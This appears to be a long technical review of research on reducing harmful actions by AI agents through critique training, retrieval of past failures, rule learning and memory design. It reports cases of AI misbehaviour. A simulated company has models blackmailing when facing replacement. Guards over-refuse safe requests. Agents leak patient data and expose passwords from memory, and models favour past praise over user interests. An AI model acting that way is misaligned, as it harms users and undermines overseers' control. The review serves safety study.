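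Suppose an agent makes four careless attempts at the database task in a sandbox, and each earns a reward of 0. It then reads a critique and makes a fifth attempt, in which it checks the name and earns 1. The average reward is 0.2. Critique-GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the careful run a weight of 0.8 and each careless run a weight of −0.2. Training then makes the careful run more likely and the careless runs less likely, in proportion to these weights.

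Detailed critiques led to far more correct answers than feedback that only marked the answer wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. On a further try, it solved 7% of these problems when told only that its answer was wrong, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique.

The difference was smaller after training. Average accuracy on eight reasoning tests was 42.7% with the better of two standard methods, 44.6% with bare verdicts and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. Adding one randomly chosen revision to each group contributed only 0.6 points. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to the parts of the revisions to which the model assigned low probability. So the critique helps the model find a better answer, but the benefit also depends on the training method.

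An accident like the one in the post-mortem might never trigger a critique in this system. The model gets to try again only if all its attempts fail. If it is rewarded for clearing the database, it can succeed without checking which database it is deleting, as long as that happens to be the test one. The developer would have to reward the model for checking, or put a production database in the sandbox and penalise the model for deleting it.

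### Anticipating harm

Two later projects measured safety directly, though neither trains a model on critiques in quite the form Chen and colleagues used. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) have a model criticise its answer before writing it. The model lists ways its response could do harm, explains the consequences, sets itself constraints, and then answers. In the database example, it might note that the address could lead to production and that customer orders could be lost, then decide to read the name before deleting anything.

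A developer can get this behaviour through prompting alone or by training the model. For training, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the lists and the answers that followed from them. The model was fine-tuned on these, then trained with GRPO using a reward based on a moderation program's safety rating of its final answer.

The researchers tested models on questions about professional ethics and in a simulated company. In the simulation, a model acts as an agent and can resort to blackmail or worse when it faces replacement or a conflict of goals. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

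| Method | Harmfulness of answers on professional ethics (1–5) | Runs with a harmful action in the simulated company |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3.12 | 7% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 2.91 | 10% |
| Instruction to be safe | 2.39 | 6% |
| Instruction to list harms first | 2.02 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 1.95 | 4% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 2% |
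| Fine-tuning on lists of harms and safe answers | 1.58 | 1% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 0% |

Unlike the maths results, the simulation provides some evidence about actions. But the rates were low from the start, so the trained versions differ by only one to four runs in a hundred. Most of the improvement over no special instructions comes from the instruction to list harms, which doesn't change the weights.

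A further experiment suggests that describing failures wasn't what made the fine-tuning work. Kim and colleagues rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead of harms, without changing the amount of text. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each version. The two copies were equally safe on a test of harmful requests, and the copy that listed goals had a slightly lower harmfulness score on professional ethics, 1.01 against 1.23.

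Both copies also refused 98% of safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. The training data consisted only of refusals, and both models had learned to refuse almost everything. The larger Qwen3-8B, trained with the full method including reinforcement learning, still refused 36.1% of such requests. Adding a penalty for refusing safe requests reduced this only to 32.0%. These figures make the safety scores in the table less impressive.

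### Repairing explanations that got worse

Training on reasons can also cause harm. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question about demographic groups requires recognising a real difference between them. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The models give a short explanation, then answer yes or no.

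Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to imitate explanations that a teacher model wrote after receiving the correct answers. Llama's accuracy rose from 39.0% to about 68%, but in 435 of 1,624 test cases its explanation was more harmful than the one it gave before training. In one example, its answer to a question about a diocese became correct, but its explanation now claimed that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The teacher's explanations had such problems for only 2% of prompts, so Llama had mostly not copied these problems from the teacher.

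To repair this, a classifier and a judge model picked out the explanations that had become worse. The teacher then wrote safer ones for the same prompts, and the student trained on those, with the serious cases repeated more often. The number of worsened explanations fell to 119, and accuracy stayed about the same. This method is training on revisions, because the judge's critique helps select the cases but the student never reads it or learns to write it.

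The reduction from 435 to 119 is hard to generalise from, because Pan and colleagues measured it on the same test prompts they had used for the repair. It shows that the model learned the corrections it was given. On four other test sets, a toxicity classifier's scores improved significantly on two and did not change significantly on the rest. A hate-speech classifier's scores worsened on two, which the researchers attribute mainly to the classifier flagging replies that quote hateful claims in order to reject them.

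Giving the teacher stricter safety instructions at the start cut the number of worsened explanations from 435 to 182, but it also reduced accuracy on the questions where groups should be treated alike from 71.6% to 59.6%. Correcting specific failures afterwards was more successful and preserved more of the model's ability.

### Turning the post-mortem into critiques

Once the hindsight is removed, the invented post-mortem already contains most of what a developer needs for a critique. The critique can include "You hadn't read the database's name" but not "You lost nine hours of orders," which was known only after the mistake.

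As with penalties and preference pairs, the developer also needs examples of good runs to prevent over-refusal. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues got their best results when half of the student's answers were correct and half were wrong. In a matching example for the database, the agent would read the name, find that it is the test database and delete the tables. The critique would be "You confirmed that this was the test database, so the deletion was safe."

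Training on the revision seems safer for an agent that already follows instructions well, because training on the critique made Llama 3.1 much worse at following them. Training on the revision also teaches the model to write the command it should have run. With either method, the developer should test the agent in a sandbox, giving it only the original request.

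## Can an agent avoid harm by looking up similar past failures?

Retrieval lets an agent read about a past accident just before it acts in a similar situation, whereas a model trained on the accident has to use the lesson without that help. The agent still has to work out how the old case applies to the present one.

### How the lookup works

Most systems compare texts by means of embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

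$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the company in the invented post-mortem keeps a store of accident records. Months later, another agent gets a request to empty a staging database. Just before its first deletion command, the software around the agent pauses it and runs a lookup:

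1. The software describes the situation and the proposed action: "A developer wants the staging database emptied. The agent has connected with the address in the configuration file. It is about to delete every table."
2. It embeds this description and compares it with the situation and action fields of every stored record.
3. It adds the closest records to the agent's input, including their outcomes and recommendations.
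4. The agent decides whether to continue, check something or stop.

With invented similarities, the search might produce this:

| Stored case | Similarity | Lesson for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cleared a "test" database whose address led to production | 0.86 | Read the database's name first |
| An agent deleted old backups to free disk space, including the only copy of some files | 0.71 | Check that another copy exists |
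| An agent emailed a discount to the wrong customers | 0.32 | None (too dissimilar to retrieve) |

The first case gives the agent a good reason to display the database's name, but the search would return the same case if the address really did lead to a staging database. The search only measures how alike two descriptions are, and the description doesn't reveal where the address leads. The old accident therefore justifies a check but doesn't show that the deletion is wrong. An agent that treats every match as proof that the action is harmful will refuse a lot of safe work.

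### Crash reports as a guide to driving

Driving is an unusually direct way to test what failure reports add to such a store. Self-driving systems learn mainly from accident-free journeys, which show little about where danger begins. *The Case for Negative Data*, by Patrikar and colleagues, combined recordings of such journeys with about 1,400 crash reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The researchers rewrote the crash reports from one driver's viewpoint, then split the reports and recordings into short descriptions of the road, the driver's car and the obstacles around it.

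The search compares these elements separately. If $G_q$ is the present scene and $G$ a stored one, their similarity is

$$S(G_q,G)=\sum_{t} w_t \max_{v,\,u}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi(v),\phi(u)\big)$$

Here $t$ runs over the kinds of element, $v$ and $u$ are elements of that kind in the two scenes, and $\phi$ is the embedding. The weights $w_t$ sum to one. If the best matches are 0.9 for the road, 0.8 for the car and 0.4 for the obstacles, equal weights give a score of 0.7. The description of the present scene includes the proposed action, so a proposal to turn left can retrieve different cases from a proposal to stop at the same junction.

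GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received a camera image, a description of the scene and one of ten actions, such as stopping or merging left. It classified the action as unsafe, as safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or as reasonable. The researchers compared its answers with human judgments of 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 in each class.

| Cases in the store | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
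|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Accident-free journeys only | 27% | 68% |
| Accident-free journeys and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Without any cases, the model was too cautious and called 37% of the reasonable actions unsafe. With accident-free journeys, the figure rose to 41%. Only the crash reports made it much better at recognising acceptable driving, which the researchers attribute to the contrast between real failures and normal journeys.

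However, compared with using no cases, the full store led the model to miss about 90 more unsafe actions while recognising about 120 more reasonable ones. This is a bad trade for anyone trying to prevent accidents, because a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed danger can kill someone. The model made the worst mistake it could, calling an unsafe action reasonable, for 36% of the unsafe actions.

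Many of the missed dangers occurred when the retrieved reports didn't closely match the present scene. The researchers think the model treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. That can't fully explain the misses, because a store without crash reports never returns a matching crash, and the model still recognised 68% of unsafe actions with that store. Perhaps retrieving a poorly matched crash leads the model to judge the action safe because the present scene is different. The study didn't test this possibility separately.

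The researchers propose using a larger and more varied collection of reports, since their budget didn't cover the agency's full set, and telling the model to work out what could go wrong, instead of defaulting to "safe", when the search finds nothing similar. They tested neither remedy, but they did try giving the model more time to think by having it propose alternative actions, retrieve cases for each, and compare them before judging the original action. With this change, the model still recognised 53% of reasonable actions, and the share of unsafe actions it called reasonable fell from 36% to 24%. The whole process may be too slow for a moving car, so the researchers suggest using it to review recordings.

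A company with only a few recorded database accidents would have the same coverage problem. Most searches would return a poor match, and an agent might conclude from an irrelevant accident that its own plan was safe. It seems better to set a minimum similarity and, when no case reaches it, tell the agent that the store covers few kinds of accident.

### Consulting the memory only after a first decision

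*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of weak matches by having a driving model, GPT-6 Astra, decide first without past cases. The system searches its failure memory only if a nearby vehicle poses enough risk. If the best-matching case favours the action the model chose, the decision stands. Otherwise, the model reads the case and decides again.

The cases also contain more than a report of a real crash, which usually covers only what the driver actually did. After a simulated collision, the system goes back to the last recorded moment when the car could still have avoided it, then tries every available action from there under four versions of the traffic. The stored case lists the actions that left a way to avoid a collision in all four versions, and the actions that left no way to avoid one in at least half of them.

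In a highway simulator, the model finished 83.3% to 93.3% of runs without a collision, depending on the traffic. The strongest competing system finished 76.7% to 86.7%, or six fewer runs out of 90 in each of three settings. In the hardest setting, adding the stored cases to information about recent traffic raised the model's success rate from 66.7% to 83.3%. The rate was lower, at 78.9%, when a language model's reflections on each accident replaced the tested alternatives, and higher, at 90.0%, when the stored cases came from the same kind of traffic as the test.

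The gains were much smaller on recorded traffic from real roads. The researchers simulated what would follow each decision and compared the highest risk the car faced with the risk after the human driver's actual choice. The system drew on 30 stored cases, all from the simulator.

| Recorded traffic | Reduction in risk without stored cases | Reduction in risk with stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| highD | 1.68% | 3.64% |
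| NGSIM | 7.43% | 9.12% |
| "Extreme" events | 2.01% | 1.76% |

On the extreme events, the memory changed three of 138 decisions, leading to two lane changes and one decision to stop slowing down. Average risk was slightly higher than without the memory. Three changes are too few to prove that the memory does harm in these situations, where a driver would most want advice, but there is no sign that it helps either.

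### Turning incidents into rules

A system can condense an old case into a rule and check later plans against it, instead of showing the case to the agent. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates this. After each step an agent takes, the system checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it guides the agent through containing the damage and, where possible, repairing it. The agent then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The resulting rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

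The researchers ran agents based on GPT-5 through risky tasks three times, keeping the rules from one round to the next.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Does household tasks in a simulator | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because each agent got the same tasks in all three rounds. A rule written after an incident in the first round was then tested on the identical task in the second. The coding tasks within each of the 25 categories were also so alike that one hand-written rule per category was usually enough to detect the incidents. The experiment shows that the system can stop an agent from repeating a mistake on a task it has already seen, but it is only weak evidence about new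 kinds of accident.

A system could also reach zero incidents by blocking everything. Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks, chosen to resemble the dangerous ones, or on 35 harmless browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only eight of those 35. They report no test on harmless tasks for the coding agent. A rule against copying system files could easily interfere with an administrator's backup.

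It is difficult to choose how general a rule should be. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write rules for detecting incidents, some were as narrow as "put metal fork in microwave", which misses other metal objects. Others were as broad as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which could apply to someone heating soup. Wang and colleagues found that checks which match the text of an action were weaker than other defences, because rephrased attacks still got through and caused harm. In the database accident, a rule against the word `DROP` would miss `TRUNCATE`. A rule against deleting tables before reading the database's name covers both commands and still allows a safe deletion.

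Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, criticise earlier systems for learning from tasks they could revisit. They gave an agent 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, each only once, and updated its safety instructions, memory and permission rules after every task. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 18.0% of tasks, compared with 28.4% when these components stayed fixed, and the task success rate rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. They then stopped the updates and tested the agent on 300 further tasks, two thirds of them from work settings it hadn't met before. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.7% of these tasks, compared with 24.3% when they used only a fixed guard model, which judges whether the agent's actions are risky.

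This is much better evidence that lessons can carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because other components changed along with the memory. The system also received the benchmark's safety verdict after every task, which is far more feedback than real users provide.

### How far should one case reach?

Users of a deployed agent report only some of its mistakes, and some of their reports are wrong. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, designed a memory for these conditions. It helps a guard model decide whether to allow or refuse an action. A language model turns reported mistakes into general rules, but a rule stays out of use until there is enough evidence for it. If a rule has proved right $s$ times and wrong $c$ times, its confidence is

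$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible for the rule, given its record. Its 5% quantile, $Q_{0.05}$, is a cautious estimate of that accuracy, because the true value has a 95% chance of being higher. When the rule has never been wrong, the formula simplifies to $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. One success gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The default threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five successes before it reaches the guard, or about seven if it has also been wrong once.

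When similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules that describe how the cases differ. For deletions, one rule could cover cases where the agent has confirmed that it is connected to the test database, and another could cover cases where it hasn't. The system doesn't apply the confidence test to these rules, because they are meant to warn the guard that the general rule may not apply.

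Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on two privacy benchmarks and a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. After each day, the guard learned the correct answers only for its own mistakes. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

| What the guard retrieves | Score with correct reports | Score with 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
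| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| General and narrow rules, with the confidence test (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.917 |

General rules were more useful than individual cases when the reports were correct. They lost this advantage when a fifth of the reports were wrong, because a rule based on a wrong report can affect many later decisions. The confidence test made little difference with correct reports, but removing it when a fifth were wrong lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854.

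For rare, severe accidents, this much caution is a drawback. A general rule from one database post-mortem would stay out of use, and a company shouldn't have to lose five databases before the rule applies. LiSA allows a lower threshold for rules that block actions than for rules that permit them, so a warning about irreversible deletion could take effect sooner. Kim and colleagues offer this as an option but haven't shown that it reliably controls the two kinds of error.

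*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores each case with a harmless look-alike to keep the case from being applied too broadly. Its guard looks for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that an attacker has reworded to get past a model's safety training. Each memory entry describes the attacker's strategy, when to block a request, and when to allow one that only resembles it. After an embedding search retrieves entries, a language model discards those that don't apply. The researchers added the system's components one at a time and tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents and harmless counterparts.

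| What the guard uses | Harmful tasks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured descriptions of attacks | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| The same plus conditions for blocking and allowing | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same, learned from attacks paired with harmless look-alikes | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same plus the check for relevance | 21.7% | 14.0% |

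With structured descriptions of attacks, the guard stopped many more harmful tasks but also refused more than twice as many harmless ones. Adding a field for safe conditions to the record didn't solve this until there were actual harmless examples to fill it from. With those examples, refusals of harmless tasks fell by more than half, and the guard let through only slightly more harmful ones.

In the main comparison on AgentHarm, the complete system refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, depending on the type of attack, while four other guards refused 28% to 85%. But it let through 53% of harmful tasks under the most effective attack, which uses persuasion. The guards that stopped more harmful tasks under that attack refused over half of the harmless ones. The low refusal rate also didn't transfer well to other models. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B, the model used in all their other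 tests, with each of four other models, the system refused 11% to 48% of harmless tasks.

Most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker, so these figures don't predict how well the method would prevent ordinary accidents. A company could still easily copy the pairing by storing its post-mortem next to one of the safe deletions that the training methods also need.

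*SteerBench-Work* (2026) pairs real incidents with safe "mirror" cases, which can test whether an agent distinguishes harmful actions from safe ones that look similar. In one pair, an agent has to issue debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients based on averaged annual income. In the mirror case, only one person's notice is pending, and the records confirm the overpayment. Other cases contain a visible warning sign along with signed or structured evidence that resolves it. An agent that has only learned to refuse anything resembling an accident would fail these safe cases.

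### Lookup compared with training

Choi and colleagues also compared their memory with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same interactions that had filled the memory, then tested the fine-tuned guard and the guard with the memory on a type of attack missing from those interactions. Only the memory kept learning during the test. Averaged over six types of attack, the guard with the memory let through 12.7% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned guard 0.9%. But the fine-tuned guard refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests, depending on the attack, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for the guard with the memory.

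The difference was larger on XSTest, a separate set of harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 16.0% of them, and adding the memory reduced this to 9.1%. The fine-tuned versions refused 26.9% or 52.5% on average, depending on which attacks their training had covered. A new memory entry affects only the requests that retrieve it, whereas fine-tuning had made the guard more likely to refuse requests in general. The fine-tuned guard is still the better choice if blocking attacks is all that matters.

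The two methods can work together. Cheng and colleagues also trained their guard model on the experience from the first half of their 1,024 tasks, which lowered unsafe outcomes over the whole series from 18.0% to 14.0%. This training made no difference to safety on the 300 further tasks, but training on the full series reduced unsafe outcomes there from 23 to 17.

Retrieval also makes it easier to find out why an agent behaved as it did. If an agent refuses to clear a database, an operator can see which case the search returned, correct or delete it, and run the request again. It is harder to trace a refusal to one training example. Deleting a case is less simple once a system has merged several reports into one rule, so LiSA records which reports each rule came from. Being able to add cases easily is also a risk, because an error in a shared memory can reach every agent that searches it.

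Training costs money once, while a lookup slows every decision that uses it. Xiao and colleagues measured an increase from 27 to 40 seconds on harmless household tasks. The guard by Choi and colleagues took about 13 seconds per request on their hardware, but 2.3 seconds without its relevance check. A 13-second delay is acceptable before deleting a database but too long for a car that needs to brake. The driving system by Guo and colleagues used about 3,100 input tokens per decision, three times as many as the strongest competing system.

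Some accidents can be prevented without a lookup. Wang and colleagues advise builders to keep production credentials where an agent can't access them, which would have protected the customer orders in the post-mortem even if the agent had no information about earlier accidents.

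## When does a memory of past failures make an agent worse?

An agent can build its own memory of failures by storing a log of each run, a lesson it drew from the run, or both. Unlike the log, the lesson is an inference and may be wrong.

Suppose an agent clears the test database without first checking the name of the database it has connected to, and this time the address does lead to the test database. The log accurately shows a successful run. From it, the agent might draw the lesson "To clear the test database, connect with the credentials in the configuration file and delete every table." That lesson works while the address leads to the test database, but following it will delete the production tables if the address ever leads to production.

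Three designs made stored lessons common. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. ExpeL (2024) keeps a list of general rules and revises it as more runs come in. ReasoningBank (2025) turns successful and failed runs into short reasoning strategies, then retrieves the ones that came from similar tasks. All three leave the model's weights unchanged.

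### How a wrong lesson comes back

Deleting a wrong lesson may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that they call error reproduction. In the database case it would run like this:

1. The agent concludes from one lucky run that it can delete tables without reading the database's name.
2. It reads this lesson before later tasks and skips the check, and most of those runs succeed.
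3. The logs of those runs go into its memory.
4. When it next looks through its logs for lessons, it finds many successful runs without a check and draws the same conclusion again.

If someone deletes the lesson after the third step, the logs still lead back to it.

The researchers' alternative stores only logs and outcomes. For each new task, the agent finds similar past runs and either reads them as they are or writes new guidance from them. This guidance can be a pattern of actions or a plan drawn from successes, or a set of warnings drawn from failures. The agent discards the guidance after the task. A wrong conclusion can still influence later guidance through the logs, but the agent no longer reads it as an established rule.

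One study compared memory designs on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. Each agent built its memory over ten rounds of practice, then attempted 134 other tasks with the memory frozen.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Reflexion | 46.7% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Logs only | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
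| Lessons only | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Logs and lessons | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Logs, with fresh guidance for each task | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

ExpeL cut Llama's success rate by three quarters but greatly improved Qwen's and Gemma's. Fresh guidance worked best with Llama and Qwen, while Reflexion was slightly ahead with Gemma. Developers therefore can't choose a memory design from results on a different model. These figures measure task success, not harm.

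In another comparison, the researchers changed only what happened to the guidance after use. When Llama stored it for later tasks, its success rate on ALFWorld was 26.7%, slightly worse than with no memory. Qwen's success rate fell much less, from 96.0% to 92.7%. Storing the guidance also lowered both models' success rates on WebShop, the simulated shop.

This shows that stored guidance can hurt, but not that the cause is the loop, in which bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. To look for the loop, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if agents succeeded clearly less often in tasks where they read it. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from runs where the agent had read a suspect lesson were suspect more often. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent that keeps failing at one kind of task will draw all its lessons about those tasks from failures.

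A separate test on 30 tasks measured the immediate effect of wrong lessons. Qwen succeeded in 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed only about one fewer task with wrong lessons than with none, so most of any damage from bad lessons would have to build up over time or come from worse lessons than these.

General lessons can help less than the individual cases they summarise, even when the lessons are based on correct answers. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models critique their own answers to training questions after seeing the correct answers. Summarising all the critiques into general advice raised average accuracy on new questions by 3.7 percentage points. Retrieving the critiques from five similar questions raised it by 7.6 points, and using both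 raised it by 8.1. On medical questions that each depended on a different fact, the general advice lowered the accuracy of one model, gpt-oss-20b, from 66.8% to 60.4%.

### Lessons that are always in view

A correct lesson can also make an agent worse if the agent reads it at the wrong time. Advice to broaden a search after several empty results is useful only while the searches are failing. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) describes a shopping agent that had recovery rules in its input throughout a task. It found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

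That agent used ACE, a system that maintains a growing playbook of advice. The agent did better after the researchers deleted the lessons about failures from the playbook. Its average WebShop reward rose from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1, and the share of steps it completed on a set of recorded web tasks rose from 56.2% to 64.3%.

Their own system, Sentry, keeps its playbook out of the agent's input. A monitor checks the agent's latest steps for invalid actions, repetition, stalled progress and reasoning that doesn't fit what the agent has observed. It corrects invalid actions directly. For the other failures, it shows the agent up to five lessons from failures of the same type. It then watches the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

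Ji and colleagues tested timing separately from content by keeping one playbook fixed and varying only when the agent saw it. The monitor and its other repairs stayed on in all three conditions.

| When the agent sees the lessons | WebShop reward (0–1) | Steps completed on recorded web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Only during a matching failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| During a matching failure, with the whole playbook also in view throughout | 0.296 | 59.9% |

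Keeping the playbook in the agent's input removed about half of the benefit, though the agent still did better than with no lessons. The longer input may explain part of the loss.

Good timing also means giving no advice when nothing is wrong. When the monitor gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no help. In another experiment, the researchers continued runs from 200 points where Sentry had found a failure, once with its advice and once without. The advised run scored higher in 74 cases and lower in 25.

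These experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, although Sentry also helped the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A greater limitation for accident prevention is that Sentry intervenes only after signs of trouble appear. The agent in the invented post-mortem wrote valid commands and made steady progress, so such a monitor might detect nothing until the first table had been deleted. For irreversible actions, the proposed command itself has to trigger retrieval of the lesson, as in the lookup before the first deletion.

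### Linking lessons to their source

An agent that reads only a lesson can't check it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 cases where an agent with memory failed a task that the same model had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model compared the runs and traced 184 of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the lesson was wrong. In the others, the lesson didn't apply to the task, the agent misused it, or the memory contained a better one.

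In one case, a rule from ExpeL implied that a task was complete once an object was beside a lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, even though the rule contradicted the log of the run it came from.

WikiTrace, the researchers' system, links each lesson to two other texts: a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and the full log of that run. The agent starts each task with all the lessons in view. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks a detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails. In the database example, the agent could follow the lesson about deleting tables back to its log and see that the agent in the original run had never established which database it was connected to.

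Average scores can hide the damage that memory does, so Lee and colleagues measured two rates:

$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{success with memory} \mid \text{failure without})$$

$$\text{Regression} = P(\text{failure with memory} \mid \text{success without})$$

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. If memory has a Gain of 40% and a Regression of 10%, the agent solves 8 of the 20 tasks it used to fail and fails 8 of the 80 it used to solve. It still solves 80 tasks in total, so its average score doesn't change.

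Across eight test sets, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 80.3 with ExpeL, 81.7 with ReasoningBank and 90.2 with WikiTrace. With WikiTrace's lessons but not its sources, agents averaged 87.0, so most of the improvement came from the lessons. The links to the sources did more to prevent damage, cutting Regression from 6.5% to 4.5%. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a Regression of 9.7%, because a model doesn't act the same way each time. Some tasks are therefore lost by chance, and a developer needs such a rerun to know how many.

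The researchers also built memories from only successful runs or only failed runs, on crafting and school science tasks. Lessons from failures led to higher scores than lessons from successes, and using both led to the highest scores. But without the sources, lessons from failures also caused the most Regression, at 9.3% and 9.4% on the two test sets, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% with the sources. So failures are worth storing, but the lessons agents draw from them need more checking.

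A link only gives the agent a chance to check. In the simulated text worlds, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. A careless deletion looks like an easy task, so an agent might not open the source. If a public accident report has no log, the link may lead only to someone else's interpretation.

### Does accumulated memory make agents less safe?

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety directly, using memories of routine work with no attacker involved. The office-assistant agents handled email for an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar and employees of Enron, whose real emails are public. After every 200 messages, the researchers froze a copy of the memory and tested it on the same 40 requests, so any trend had to come from the memory.

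A violation counted as caused by memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response to the same request without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. In a typical case, an assistant answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records.

In the two invented offices, the rate for designs that search widely through old messages rose to between 30% and 50% as stored history grew. The rate for a design that keeps only recent messages stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. The rates for Enron were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the messages changed some rates but didn't remove the trend, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

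These rates greatly overstate the everyday risk. The researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, and the judge model was too strict. A human reviewer confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. The upward trend is more reliable, because the judge's errors did not depend on the length of the memory and a random set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

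A second experiment used agents with access to files and a command line. Each agent's memory contained a note about a routine task, and following the note would expose passwords. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work. As they added more, agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, although the note hadn't changed. No agent ever pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on another.

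Memory can also make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a ReasoningBank memory built only from harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful tasks in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, no memory | With memory | With extra instructions of equal length |
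|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

Input length explains almost none of the increase. The stored lessons described how to get tasks done, and the researchers conclude that the lessons made the agents more inclined to act. Retrieving more lessons at once made this worse.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With those strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%.

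None of these memories consisted mainly of failures, and a store of accident records would presumably make an agent more cautious. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues added an agent's refusals of harmful tasks to its memory. This limited the rise in harmful actions, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, a trade-off also seen with guard memories.

Recording failures doesn't help if the agent's idea of failure is wrong. Shao and colleagues invented 40 histories of past actions and user feedback, including successes and failures, and gave each model a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose what had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. One model, whose history showed reassurance pleasing patients, advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A database agent whose users praise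 quick work would collect similar evidence for skipping the check.

### Conditions for using a failure memory

For the company in the invented post-mortem, these findings suggest attaching conditions to the stored record:

| Condition | Setting for the database record |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Show it only when the agent is about to delete or overwrite stored data |
| Timing | Show it before the first such command, and remove it once the agent has made the check |
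| Evidence | Link it to the session log, or mark the cause as unconfirmed if there is no log |
| Expiry | Review it whenever the credentials or addresses change |
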